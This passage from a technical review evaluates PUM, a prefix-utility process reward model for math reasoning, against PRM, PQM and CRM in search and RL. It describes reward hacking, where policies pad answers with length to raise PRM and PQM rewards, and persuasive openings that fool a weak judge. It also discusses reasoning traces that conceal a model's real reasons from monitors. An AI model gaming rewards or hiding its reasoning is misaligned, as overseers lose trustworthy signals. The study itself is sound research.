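Zhou and colleagues tried to use the solver-dependent component by weighting students according to their unaided solve rates on each problem. PUM-Weak weights the weak, medium and strong groups 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and PUM-Strong reverses these weights. If a prefix scores 1.2 higher than an alternative for the weak group, the same for the medium group and 1.2 lower for the strong group, the weighted difference is +0.6 under PUM-Weak and −0.6 under PUM-Strong. In their tests, PUM-Weak worked better for a weaker policy and PUM-Strong for a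 stronger one. This weighting can't account for traits that don't depend on solve rate, such as Qwen3-1.7B's resistance to distraction.

### Turning scores into step rewards

For reinforcement learning, the team splits each of the policy's solutions into at most eight segments and rewards each segment with the change in score,

$$A_t=U(x,p_t)-U(x,p_{t-1}),$$

where $p_t$ is the prefix after segment $t$. In this invented example, PUM gives the empty prefix a score of 0.2.

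| Segment | Score afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | 0.2 | 0 |
| Doubles, subtracts and finds $x=1$ | 1.4 | +1.2 |
| Writes $3y=29$ instead of $3y=21$ | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Concludes that $y=29/3$ | −0.7 | −0.1 |

Every token in a segment receives half of that segment's reward. One version of training uses only this signal. The other adds it to the signal from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several solutions to a problem and compares each one's final-answer reward with the group's average. If all the sampled solutions are wrong, GRPO gives no signal, but PUM can still reward the second segment above.

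By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward of −2.0 means that PUM gives an 88% probability to the shorter prefix being better. It doesn't measure how far the solve rate fell, so a small but obvious setback could receive as large a penalty as a severe one.

Step rewards also require scores that are comparable at different points in the same solution. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes a scorer for coding agents that ranks attempts cut off at the same point, and concludes that it is therefore unsuitable as a general PRM. PUM's pairs of neighbouring cuts address this problem, but they run only from 10% to 90% of a solution. They leave out the empty prefix and the complete solution, whose scores PUM needs to reward the first and last segments. Zhou and colleagues report that PUM works at cuts it didn't see in training, which makes this gap less of a concern.

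The formula resembles potential-based shaping, which can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. *Length Value Model* (2026) lists conditions for this guarantee, including a scoring function that stays fixed during training. A frozen PUM meets that condition, but its rewards over a whole solution add up to $U(x,y)-U(x,\varnothing)$, where $y$ is the complete solution. A policy can therefore raise its total reward by ending with a solution that PUM overrates. The score in *Length Value Model* predicts the remaining length, so it approaches zero at the end of any solution and gives no such bonus. Like PAVs, PUM also falls outside the guarantee because its training credits each segment only with its own change in score.

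*SHAPE* (2026) also rewards changes in a prefix's estimated potential, but it multiplies the potential after each segment by a discount that depends on the segment's length. With a discount of 0.95, a segment that leaves the potential at 0.8 receives a reward of $0.95(0.8)-0.8=-0.04$. PUM's formula has no discount, so a segment of any length that leaves the score unchanged receives zero.

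## Does scoring by gain work better than scoring by correctness or value?

Zhou and colleagues compared PUM with three other reward models, and PUM did best both at guiding search and at training a policy. All four start from the same 4-billion-parameter language model and produce scores through the same kind of added network. But they learned from different labels, and in some cases from different solutions, so the results alone don't show that gain is the better thing to measure.

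### The rival reward models

One rival is an ordinary PRM trained on the step labels from *Math-Shepherd*. It represents scoring by correctness.

The process Q-value model (PQM) represents scoring by value. Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, reason that a capable policy's chance of success rises slightly with each correct step and drops sharply at a wrong one. They therefore train PQM to rank the steps of a solution. Let $Q_1, Q_2, \dots$ be its scores for the correct steps in order, $W$ the set of wrong steps, and $Q_0=0$ the score of the bare problem. The loss averages this term over the correct steps and the bare problem:

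$$-\log\frac{e^{Q_t}}{\sum_{j=0}^{t}e^{Q_j}+\sum_{w\in W}e^{Q_w+\zeta}},$$

where the margin $\zeta$ pushes wrong steps well below correct ones. Suppose $\zeta=2$, the first correct step scores 1 and a later wrong step scores −3. If the second correct step also scores 1, its loss is 0.92, but if it scores 2, its loss is only 0.44. PQM therefore learns to score each correct step above the one before it, even if the new step only restates the question.

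Li and Li trained PQM on *Math-Shepherd*'s hard labels and counted every step after the first error as wrong. These labels mark steps only as correct or wrong and don't include solve rates. PQM still outperformed a PRM trained by classification on the same data. For each of 500 MATH problems, each model chose among 128 solutions generated by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy was 51.4% with PQM and 39.8% with the classification PRM.

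The conditional reward model (CRM) turned out to be PUM's strongest rival. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train it to predict $h_t$, the probability that a solution first goes wrong at step $t$, given that all the earlier steps were right. The score of a prefix is the probability that nothing has gone wrong so far, and the reward for a step is the change in the logarithm of that score:

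$$S_t=\prod_{k=1}^{t}(1-h_k),\qquad r_t=\log S_t-\log S_{t-1}=\log(1-h_t).$$

If the first three steps have error probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.60, the score falls from 0.95 to 0.90 and then 0.36, and the third step's reward is −0.92. Because the score can never rise, a step that makes progress and one that restates the question can both receive a reward of at most zero. CRM therefore also scores correctness, although it treats an error as permanent.

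Zhou and colleagues trained the PRM and CRM on *Math-Shepherd* labels. To isolate the effect of scoring by gain, they trained PQM on the same prefixes as PUM, with what they call "value-style process scores". This is their most controlled comparison, but it is hard to interpret because they don't state which models' solve rates supplied those scores, or whether they kept Li and Li's loss.

### Searching with each reward model

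In the beam search experiments, the policy wrote $N$ candidate prefixes at each stage, adding at most 256 tokens each time. The table gives the percentage of 500 MATH problems solved with the smallest and largest $N$.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-3B, $N=4$ | Qwen2.5-3B, $N=100$ | Llama-3.1-8B, $N=4$ | Llama-3.1-8B, $N=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM | 66.4 | 69.2 | 43.2 | 23.0 |
| PQM | 65.6 | 66.0 | 42.8 | 53.0 |
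| CRM | 67.6 | 74.6 | 50.2 | 65.6 |
| PUM | 71.8 | 78.0 | 57.4 | 73.6 |

PUM was also best at two intermediate values of $N$, and at all four values on GAOKAO2023, a set of Chinese college entrance exam problems. Across these 16 settings, it beat the next-best method by 2.3 to 10.7 percentage points.

The individual figures are less certain than they look. Every accuracy on the MATH problems is a multiple of 0.2, which is consistent with a single run over 500 problems. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, averaged their beam search results over three runs. PUM's 3.4-point lead over CRM with the Qwen policy at $N=100$ is a difference of 17 problems. If the two searches made independent errors, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.7 points, so this lead could be luck. The 8-point lead with Llama is much harder to explain by luck. PUM's wins in all 16 settings are also good evidence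 in its favor, although the settings share problems and so aren't independent tests. Hariri and colleagues recommend reporting uncertainty estimates suited to the search procedure, which would have helped here.

Zhou and colleagues say that PUM's advantage grows with the search budget. This is broadly true against the PRM but not always against CRM. When Llama was the policy, the PRM did far worse with 100 candidates than with four. With the Qwen policy on MATH, PUM's lead over CRM fell from 4.2 points at $N=4$ to 3.4 at $N=100$.

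Some of PUM's advantage may come from preferring solutions that reach an answer and stop. Zhou and colleagues print the solutions that PUM and the PRM selected for three problems. PUM's were 195, 240 and 318 tokens long, while the PRM's were 478, 478 and 1,122. On two of the problems both solutions were correct, but the PRM's continued after the answer and began to repeat themselves. On the third, a tangent-line problem, both failed. PUM's solution had the correct slope but an algebra error in the last line, while the PRM's repeated its plan for the same calculation and never gave a final answer in the required form. Three chosen examples can't show how common this is, but a search that picks long-winded prefixes will more often hit the length limit before reaching an answer.

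Best-of-N is a cleaner test of a reward model because every model ranks the same finished solutions. Zhou and colleagues used four policies with 3 to 8 billion parameters and up to 128 solutions per problem. For the other reward models, they tried several ways of combining step scores and kept the ones that worked best. They report that PUM was the best or close to the best on the MATH and GAOKAO2023 problems, with its clearest lead at large $N$. The results on AIME 2025 were noisier because the competition has few problems. Compared with the other models, PUM also gave higher ranks to its lowest-ranked correct solutions and lower ranks to its highest-ranked wrong ones. Training on half of the preference pairs gave most of the benefit of training on all of them, so dataset size probably isn't what limits PUM.

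### Training a policy with each reward model

Reinforcement learning is a harder test of a reward model because the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 problems, either with rewards from a reward model alone or with those rewards added to GRPO's final-answer reward. The overall percentages weight each benchmark by its number of problems.

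| Reward | MATH | AMC 2023 | Minerva | AIME 2024–26 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 76.6 | 52.5 | 29.0 | 16.7 | 55.21 |
| Final answer and PRM | 75.4 | 60.0 | 25.4 | 14.4 | 53.55 |
| Final answer and PQM | 71.4 | 60.0 | 19.9 | 10.0 | 49.22 |
| Final answer and PUM | 80.4 | 70.0 | 28.7 | 17.8 | 58.09 |
| PRM only | 69.8 | 57.5 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 47.89 |
| PQM only | 70.0 | 57.5 | 20.2 | 13.3 | 48.78 |
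| PUM only | 80.2 | 65.0 | 26.1 | 20.0 | 57.21 |

The policy trained with PUM's rewards alone did slightly better than the one trained with final-answer rewards, even though PUM needs no answer key for the training problems. Adding PUM to the final-answer reward raised the overall score by 2.9 points, or 26 more correct answers out of 902. Of those 26, 19 were on MATH, the source of PUM's own training problems. The standard error of this gain would be 2.3 points if the two policies' errors were independent. It is probably smaller because both policies answered the same questions, but each reward was tested in only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

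The contrast with the other two reward models is much larger. When the policy was trained on the PRM's or PQM's rewards alone, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed as the policy learned to write longer answers that scored well but were more often wrong. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they used PRM and PQM rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on different problems. Answers became long and repetitive, and the reward rose while accuracy fell. The two sets of experiments suggest that the problem comes from these rewards rather than one team's settings.

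The way Zhou and colleagues turned the PRM's scores into rewards may be enough to explain its collapse. Each step's reward was its score minus 0.5, so a restatement of the question that the PRM scores at 0.9 gets a reward of 0.4, and so does the next restatement. PUM's reward is the change in score, so a restatement that leaves the score unchanged gets nothing. A fairer test of the PRM's labels would use a conversion that doesn't add reward for each extra step. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the method from *Stop Summation*, which relies on the lowest step reward instead of the sum, reached 76.0% on MATH without final-answer rewards, versus 71.6% for their plain PRM.

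This explanation doesn't work for PQM, because Zhou and colleagues rewarded the change in its score, as they did for PUM. But Li and Li's loss trains PQM to score each further correct step higher than the last, so a policy could raise the score by adding easy steps. If Zhou and colleagues kept that loss, PQM's preference for length may come from this ranking rule rather than from a defect in value as a measure. Reward size may also matter. Zhou and colleagues multiplied each reward model's signal by 0.5, but two models' scores can have very different spreads. Early in training, PUM's rewards were about ten times as large as GRPO's on average.

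Zhou and colleagues left CRM out of these reinforcement learning experiments because, they say, it doesn't naturally provide step scores that they could convert into segment rewards. Yet the logarithmic reward above is a step reward, and Zhang and colleagues had already used it to train the same policy. With CRM's rewards alone, their policy reached 77.8% on MATH and 43.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 76.2% and 30.0% with final-answer rewards. The AIME difference is only four problems. Their results can't be compared directly with PUM's because they used different training problems and a different algorithm, but CRM also remained stable without final-answer rewards. Zhang and colleagues attribute this stability to CRM's link between steps and outcomes. A simpler reason may be that its rewards never exceed zero, so padding can't add reward.

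Rewards based on value can also work in reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues improved accuracy by adding prefix scores, which estimate the policy's chance of success, to final-answer rewards. They kept updating their reward model during training, while Zhou and colleagues didn't update PQM or PUM. The collapse under PQM is therefore weak evidence against value-based rewards in general.

### Problems with almost no final-answer reward

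PUM's largest reported advantage was on the 5,700 problems that the base model failed in all 16 attempts. GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when every sampled solution fails. After 20 training steps, the policy trained with PUM alone was about 21 percentage points more accurate than the one trained with GRPO. GRPO needed about 5.4 times as many steps to approach the same accuracy.

GRPO nearly caught up. It samples new solutions throughout training, and occasional successes were presumably enough for the model to start learning. PUM's benefit here was mainly speed. Part of PUM's early lead might also come from teaching the model to present answers properly, which can quickly improve a Qwen base model's test scores. GRPO can't teach this while every attempt earns zero reward.

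The experiment compares PUM only with GRPO. It supports giving feedback before the final answer on hard problems, but CRM or a reward model trained on plain solve rates might have produced the same early advantage.

### What the labels cost

The estimate that labelling *Math-Shepherd* took 18.5 times as much computation as labelling PUM's data rests on simple assumptions. Zhou and colleagues assume ten steps per solution and eight rollouts per step, which gives about 35.6 million rollouts for 445,000 solutions. PUM's labels took 6.72 million. The completer for *Math-Shepherd* had 7 billion parameters, compared with an average of 2 billion for PUM's students, so

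$$\frac{35.6}{6.72}\times\frac{7}{2}\approx 18.5.$$

Zhou and colleagues say they also accounted for rollout length, but the other two factors already give 18.5, so the average lengths must have been almost equal. *Math-Shepherd* also covers grade-school problems, which PUM's data doesn't. Counting only *Math-Shepherd*'s 270,000 solutions to MATH problems reduces the ratio to about 11.

PUM did better, and its labels took far fewer resources to collect. But *SCAN* shows that developers could also collect correctness labels with fewer resources.

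### Does subtracting the unaided solve rate make a difference?

As Zhou and colleagues say, value measures whether a prefix is likely to lead to success, while gain measures whether the prefix itself improves the chance of success. Their paper doesn't derive how the subtraction affects the training labels, but the effect follows from its formulas.

PUM learns only from pairs of prefixes for the same problem, and the unaided solve rate cancels out of each pair. In the previous section's notation, student $s$'s normalised gains for the two prefixes differ by

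$$\frac{g_s(x,p_a)-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}-\frac{g_s(x,p_b)-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}=\frac{q_s(x,p_a)-q_s(x,p_b)}{\sigma_s}.$$

In the earlier example with two students, the helpful step's gain exceeded the wrong step's by 0.625 for one student and 0.375 for the other. The plain solve rates differ by the same amounts, since $6/8-1/8=0.625$ and $7/8-4/8=0.375$.

*SCAN* also uses the unaided solve rate, but it divides by it and caps the result at 1. The first student in that example solves the problem in two of eight unaided attempts, so its three measures would be:

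| Prefix | Solve rate | Gain | *SCAN*'s label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful step | 0.750 | +0.500 | 1 |
| Restated question | 0.250 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong step | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0.5 |

Solve rate and gain rank the prefixes in the same order, with the same distances between them. *SCAN*'s label doesn't distinguish the helpful step from the restatement. The division still affects training, because *SCAN* fits each label separately and trains on easy and hard problems together. The subtraction would matter in the same way if PUM were trained to predict gains directly.

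Within PUM's pairs, the unaided rate affects the result only through $\sigma_s$, which sets each student's weight. Gains and solve rates can have different standard deviations because solve rates also reflect how hard each problem is. Suppose one student's gain is 0.375 higher with the first prefix, and another's is 0.250 higher with the second. If the standard deviations of their gains are 0.30 and 0.25, the average normalised difference is $(1.25-1.00)/2\approx+0.13$. If the method used solve rates instead, with standard deviations of 0.40 and 0.25, the average would be $(0.94-1.00)/2=-0.03$, and the preference would reverse. This can happen only when students disagree, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change which prefix scores higher for a student. Many of the affected pairs would also be close enough to count as ties.

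The subtraction also makes no difference when PUM is used. Best-of-N and beam search compare candidates for the same problem, and reinforcement learning rewards the change in score within one solution, so a constant added to every score for a problem cancels in all three cases.

PUM therefore also lacks the particular advantage that Setlur and colleagues claimed for progress in beam search. For a single solver, the gain of a prefix is the total progress of all its steps. In their example, a search that can keep two prefixes chooses among extensions with values of 0.70, 0.55 and 0.50, and the 0.55 extension comes from a harmful step. If the solver's unaided rate were 0.40, the gains would be 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. A search by gain would keep the first two, as a search by value would, while Setlur and colleagues' combined score keeps the first and third. Gain can't change the ranking by value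 because it subtracts the same starting value from every prefix, whereas progress subtracts the value just before the latest step, which can differ between prefixes.

### What else could explain the lead?

If the subtraction isn't responsible for PUM's lead, a strong candidate is that PUM learns to compare different solutions to the same problem. Most of its training pairs contain prefixes of nearly equal length from two different solutions. Li and Li's PQM loss compares steps only within one solution and connects solutions only through the fixed score of the bare problem, yet beam search and Best-of-N must choose between different solutions. Zhang and colleagues make the same criticism of PQM and found that CRM was better at ranking solutions from many problems on a common scale. Matching lengths could also explain why PUM still worked on the long answers that made PQM fail.

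PUM's group of students may also help. The standard error of a solve rate near 0.5 is about 0.18 with eight rollouts and about 0.07 with 48. Using six students from several developers also makes the label depend less on one completer's particular strengths. But if PQM's value scores came from the same rollouts, PQM had both advantages too, so they can't explain why it did worse.

For the PRM and CRM, the training data could matter more than the labels. *Math-Shepherd*'s solutions come from older models and have clear step boundaries. PUM was trained on newer models' solutions cut at fixed fractions of their length, and these partial solutions probably look more like the unfinished text that a beam search produces. In the earlier comparison, *SCAN*'s method did far worse on *Math-Shepherd* solutions than on its own data, which suggests that such differences in data can have a large effect.

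There is also some reason to think that PQM was unusually weak in this comparison. When Zhang and colleagues trained every reward model on *Math-Shepherd*, CRM's accuracy in beam search on MATH at $N=100$ was 4.2 points above PQM's with one policy, 2.9 above it with another and 0.3 below it with a third. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, CRM led PQM by 8.6 and 12.6 points, even though PQM had the newer solutions. The policies and base models differ, so this isn't conclusive, but the larger gaps suggest that PQM may not have been well adapted to the newer data.

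The closest alternative in principle is a process advantage verifier, because it rewards the same quantity that adds up to gain. Zhou and colleagues discuss Setlur and colleagues' work but don't test such a verifier. Their experiments cover only mathematics, and all the policies had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, except in two tests with a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Experiments that would settle it

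Each of these comparisons would change one part of the method and keep the rest:

| Comparison | Keep the same | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| PUM trained on solve rates or on gains | Rollouts, pairs and loss | The subtraction |
| One student with 48 rollouts or six with eight each | Solutions, pairs and loss | The group of students |
| Pairs within one solution only or across solutions | Rollouts and number of pairs | Comparing different solutions |
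| Length-matched pairs or unmatched ones | Rollouts and number of pairs | Protection against long answers |
| PUM or a PRM and CRM with hard labels from the students' rollouts | Solutions and rollouts | Gain against correctness |
| PUM or a process advantage verifier with the students as provers | Solutions and rollouts | Total gain against the latest step's progress |

In the first comparison, the version trained on solve rates should use the standard deviation of each student's solve rates, because keeping $\sigma_s$ from the gains would make the two sets of labels identical. Based on the algebra, the results should be very similar even with the different scaling. If training on gains works clearly better, then the weights given to the students matter more than they appear to.

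The reinforcement learning experiments should include CRM, scale every reward model's signal to the same average size, and repeat each run several times. Researchers should also record answer length throughout training, because a reward model that is stable after a short run might not have been exploited yet.

Most of this would take fairly little compute. Zhou and colleagues have released their data, models and code, and training PUM took only two passes through 280,000 pairs on eight GPUs. If the release includes each student's solve rates, anyone could compare gain with value without generating new rollouts.

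## Which failures of weak supervision carry over to prefix scoring?

Suppose a small model computes 7 × 8 as 54. If it is used as a weak supervisor, it marks a solution containing "7 × 8 = 56" as wrong, and a strong learner trains on that label. If it is used as one of PUM's students, it continues a solution from a prefix, writes 54 for the product and gets the final answer wrong. The answer checker counts the attempt as a failure, so the model's mistaken arithmetic never becomes a label. This largely removes the problem that Burns and colleagues saw in weak-to-strong training, where strong learners' predictions matched their supervisors' labels more often than those labels were correct.

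The false belief still affects the scores, though. The student fails whenever a prefix leaves the multiplication to it, but may succeed when the prefix already includes that step, so prefixes that include it tend to score higher. Other weaknesses of the students can affect PUM's labels in the same indirect way.

| Pitfall | What the checker removes | What remains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs about answers | Credit for wrong answers | Errors in the answer key | Follows from the method |
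| Limited ability | Nothing | Good prefixes on hard problems look worthless | Calculation, and rollout labels on hard problems |
| Preference for easy steps | Credit for easy steps that lead to wrong answers | Low scores for compressed steps | PUM with different student weights |
| Shared habits | Credit for agreeing on a wrong answer | Good steps that no student can use | Indirect, from models sharing their reasoning |
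| Giving away the answer | Credit for wrong hints | High scores for correct hints | Indirect, from prefixes without the answer |
| Invalid reasoning | Credit when it leads students to wrong answers | High scores when the answer is right anyway | Experiments with other models |
| Failure on new data | Some errors in the labels | PUM's own mistakes | One test with a larger policy |

### Problems beyond the students' ability

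PUM's labels use 48 rollouts per prefix, eight from each of six students. Suppose an excellent prefix for a very hard problem raises every student's solve rate from 0 to 2%. All 48 rollouts would still fail with probability $0.98^{48}\approx0.38$, making the prefix look worthless.

| Students' solve rate with the prefix | Chance that all 48 rollouts fail |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 1% | 62% |
| 2% | 38% |
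| 5% | 9% |
| 10% | 0.6% |

If the students also fail every time after a useless prefix for the same problem, the measured difference is zero and no student does better with either prefix. The pair then presumably counts as a tie, which trains PUM to give the two prefixes equal scores. The comparison is still unreliable if there are a few successes. When one prefix has a true solve rate of 2% and the other 1%, the better prefix gets more successes only 46% of the time, and the worse one gets more 18% of the time. Reducing the chance of total failure from 38% to 5% would take 149 rollouts, about three times as many.

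*SCAN* found the same weakness in completers, which usually placed errors too early on problems they rarely solved. This weakness may affect PUM's labels less often because they come from MATH training problems, many of which small models can solve. Once trained, PUM also doesn't need the students, so it can apply what it learned from easier problems to harder ones. Zhou and colleagues' results on problems their base model had failed 16 times suggest that this works to some extent. But those problems can't have been far out of reach, since the policy trained on final answers alone eventually made progress on them too. If no student could use a certain kind of idea, PUM's training data would contain no evidence that the idea helps.

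Stronger students would move the limit, but they take more compute to run. They would also solve more of the easy problems unaided, leaving less room for a prefix to help, just as Setlur and colleagues' strongest provers showed little progress.

### Steps that suit weak solvers

A strong policy may need only a compressed argument where a small student needs every line. Suppose the policy's solve rate is 0.95 with a compressed prefix and 0.90 with a longer version, while the students' solve rate is 0.50 with the compressed prefix and 0.80 with the longer one. PUM gives the longer version the better label, even though the policy's solve rate is higher with the compressed one.

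There is some evidence that more capable models write reasoning that is harder for weaker models to use. Roytburg and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between a reasoning model's accuracy and how much its unfinished reasoning helped weaker models, or −0.37 after controlling for length. They used only problems that all 12 reasoning models had solved, so wrong answers can't explain the correlation. It is only a tendency, since Kimi-K2-Thinking was among both the most accurate and the most helpful models.

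Zhou and colleagues trained two versions of PUM with different student weights. PUM-Weak, which gives most weight to the weak group of students, worked better for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the weaker policy. PUM-Strong, which gives most weight to the strong group, worked better for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. These results are the most direct evidence about PUM, and they suggest that a scorer should learn from students whose ability is close to the policy's.

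However, the two policies come from different model families, and two of the six students are Qwen models. If those two often fell into the strong group, PUM-Strong might suit the Qwen policy for reasons other than that policy's ability. Policies of several sizes from one family would make a cleaner test. "Strong" is also relative, because even the strong group contains only small models. Changing how much each student counts can't produce evidence about a step that none of the students can use.

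### Habits that all the students share

Averaging over several students reduces errors that differ between them, but not errors they have in common. Suppose the error in each student's measured gain has a shared part with variance 0.01 and an independent part with the same variance. Averaging over six students reduces the total variance from 0.02 to $0.01+0.01/6\approx0.012$, but adding more students can't bring it below 0.01. PUM's check for disagreement can't detect the shared part, because it is the same for every student.

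Models can respond to the same text in the same way. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, gave five models each other's reasoning on 100 medical calculations, after removing any stated answers. Two models gave the same answer 25% of the time without shared reasoning and as much as 66% of the time with it, though some of these matching answers were wrong. Reasoning from OpenThinker-7B, which got 24% of the questions right by itself, lowered the accuracy of three stronger models from 38–43% to 25–26%.

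An answer checker would catch this, because the misleading reasoning made the readers fail, but a label based only on agreement might miss it. Cheng and colleagues stopped a strong model's reasoning on competition problems as soon as four weaker models agreed on the answer. Accuracy fell by 11.9 percentage points when the weaker models had to answer at once, and by 3.3 points even when they could continue reasoning first.

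The checker can't help when all the students fail after a good step, for instance because none has learned a certain method of proof. The students may also all correct the same kind of slip, which would hide it from PUM. Roytburg and colleagues found that different weak models ranked the 12 writers similarly, and that these rankings agreed well with that of the somewhat stronger OLMo-3-7B. We would expect this agreement if some reasoning is easier for everyone to use, but also if all these readers share the same habits.

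### When a useful prefix gives away the answer or is wrong

A student can also succeed without using the reasoning in the prefix. PUM's training prefixes stop before the final answer, but a solution may state its answer early and justify it afterwards. If the early answer is right, the students can copy it, and the prefix gets a high gain. Cetin and colleagues used a KL penalty to discourage such leaks in a teacher's explanations, but PUM's labels include no such penalty.

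A policy can't exploit this just by opening with a guess, because PUM has no access to the correct answer. An early wrong answer would lower the students' solve rates, so the training labels should teach PUM to distinguish good guesses from bad ones. PUM then has to judge the answer as an ORM would, but with less reasoning to go on, so it might give a plausible wrong guess a high score.

Leaked answers probably account for only part of the help that prefixes give. When Roytburg and colleagues excluded prefixes that already contained the answer, the new ranking of writers correlated with the original at 0.84 on average, although the lowest correlation was 0.61.

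Invalid reasoning is harder to deal with because it can still lead to a correct answer. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, using computer-generated word problems. A program can check every step because the quantities each calculation should use are known. In one problem, each marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A solution that adds the number of manatees instead of the number of glands still gets the right total. A student that continues from this prefix would succeed as often as it would from a valid one.

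The team trained a small model only on valid solutions. On problems like those in training, correct answers almost always came with valid solutions. On the hardest test problems, which required more operations, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid solutions. More than half of these solutions passed every syntax and arithmetic check and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. The experiment shows that a correct answer is weaker evidence of valid reasoning on unfamiliar, harder problems, where developers most need a reward model. It doesn't show how often invalid reasoning helps another model, because the model wrote these solutions for itself.

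Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, passed flawed reasoning between models. Four models each wrote solutions, then rewrote them to include one serious error and leave out the final answer. Seven other models read flawed solutions to questions they had answered correctly on their own. On average, they switched to a wrong answer 49.2% of the time on grade-school math and 27.9% of the time on science questions. In the remaining cases they still answered correctly, so their answers did not reveal the error.

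How often inserted errors misled readers depended heavily on which model wrote them. On grade-school math, errors from Phi-4-Reasoning misled readers 77% of the time, compared with 15% for those from DeepSeek-R1-14B. A score based on readers' success would therefore penalise equally invalid solutions very differently. The exact rates are uncertain, partly because annotators judged about a quarter of the flawed solutions in a sample to be incoherent. The smallest reader had also solved only 40 of the 833 math problems unaided, so its figures come from very few cases.

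*Shape of Thought* (2025), a paper on training models with wrong-answer solutions, notes that these solutions can also contain many correct steps that a model can reuse. Prefix scoring can rightly give credit for those steps. But gain can't distinguish them from invalid steps that help by luck, because it measures only the increase in solve rate.

### Does PUM work for a stronger policy?

Zhou and colleagues tested whether PUM could choose among solutions written by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They describe this model as stronger than every model that wrote the training solutions, acted as a student or served as PUM's starting point. Accuracy improved with more candidates on both the MATH and GAOKAO2023 problems.

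Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is larger than any of those models, the biggest of which has 14 billion parameters. But a newer small model can be better at mathematics than an older large one. Mimo-7B-RL, a reasoning model that wrote some of the training solutions, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, PUM's starting point, may both be better at it than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The test therefore supports the claim that PUM works for a larger policy more clearly than the claim that it works for a more capable one.

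Choosing among a strong model's solutions is also a milder test than training the model on weak labels. Training changes the model's weights, so it can absorb the supervisor's mistakes. Best-of-N leaves the weights alone, and PUM can only pick something the policy has already written. Suppose PUM wrongly gives its highest score to a flawed solution that the policy writes with probability $p$. The chance of selecting it from $N$ candidates is

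$$1-(1-p)^N\le Np.$$

If $p$ is one in a million and $N$ is 128, selection picks that solution about once in 7,800 tries. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update can make the flawed solution more likely, until the policy writes it almost every time. Zhou and colleagues used PUM's rewards to train a policy with 7 billion parameters, half as many as the largest model that wrote the training solutions. PUM's success there is encouraging, but it isn't evidence that PUM can safely train a policy far more capable than its students.

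Even in selection, PUM may miss errors near the end of a solution, because its training prefixes cover at most 90% of the text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step changes the chance of reaching the correct answer. In wrong responses from a model that doesn't reason at length before answering, the step that stated the final answer mattered most often. PUM wasn't trained on such steps, which may be why, on the tangent-line problem, it chose a solution with an algebra error in its last line.

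### What happens without an answer checker?

For an essay or a research plan, no program can compare the result with a known answer. A learned judge would have to mark the students' finished work, and the problems of weak judgement would return. Suppose the students produce sound work with probability $q$ after some prefix, and the judge accepts a share $a$ of sound work and a share $b$ of unsound work. The measured success rate is

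$$q_J=aq+b(1-q).$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same after two prefixes, their measured success rates differ by $a-b$ times the true difference. An unreliable judge then makes the difference smaller and harder to measure, but on average the better prefix still comes out ahead as long as $a$ is larger than $b$. This fails if one prefix leads students to write work that fools the judge. These invented figures compare a careful opening to a proof with a more persuasive one:

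| | Careful opening | Persuasive opening |
|---|---|---|
| Students' proofs that are sound | 40% | 20% |
| Sound proofs the judge accepts | 90% | 90% |
| Unsound proofs the judge accepts | 10% | 40% |
| All proofs the judge accepts | 42% | 50% |

The persuasive opening gets the higher score even though it halves the students' true success rate. More rollouts would make the scores more precise but would not correct this ranking. Training a policy on these scores would reward it for writing persuasive openings.

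Replacing the judge with agreement among the students wouldn't solve the problem, because agreement can rise without accuracy improving. Pal and colleagues used reinforcement learning with checked answers to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on medical calculations. Afterwards, other models that read its reasoning gave matching answers 39% of the time, up from 11%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%.

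Losing a checker matters more for some tasks than for others. Proofs are the easiest case because a program can check those written in a formal language such as Lean. But someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, and small student models may be unable to write formal proofs at all.

Judging essays depends on preferences, and weak judges have a mixed record on those. Le and colleagues tested SEAM, in which a strong model writes reasons based on general principles and a weak model then chooses the better reply. A Llama reward model trained on SEAM's labels for HelpSteer3 beat its supervisor by about 10 and 6 percentage points on two unseen datasets, but did 15.7 points worse on HelpSteer3 itself. Giving a weak judge better reasons evidently doesn't make its labels dependable.

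Research plans are probably the hardest case, because their results may take months to arrive and depend on much besides the plan. Replacing the plan with a question that has a known answer helps only partly, because a student can often guess the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as the gene questions Chan and colleagues used. An invented mechanism that merely pushes students towards "yes" would also get a high gain whenever "yes" is correct.

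### Can utility scores help with oversight?

The case for using weaker models to score prefixes is that people or weak models can check a stronger system's work only if they can follow it. Prefix gain measures whether a weaker model can build on the work, which is close to whether it can follow it. Roytburg and colleagues found evidence that, in mathematics and logic, reasoning that helps weak models is also easier for weak monitors to verify. The link was weaker for reasoning that relies on facts. Rewarding gain might therefore keep a policy's solutions readable. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a policy only for correct answers, people working under a time limit made more mistakes in judging its solutions.

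Sceptics can reply that readable reasoning may still be a false account of how the model got its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined nine models and found that they often settled on an answer internally before their written reasoning reached it, then kept writing as if they were still working it out. The paper calls written reasoning an "imperfect oversight channel" and recommends that monitors distinguish steps the model needed from plausible narration. Gain doesn't capture that distinction, because a student may benefit from a step the writer didn't use. A solution that conceals the writer's real reasons could get the same score as an honest one.

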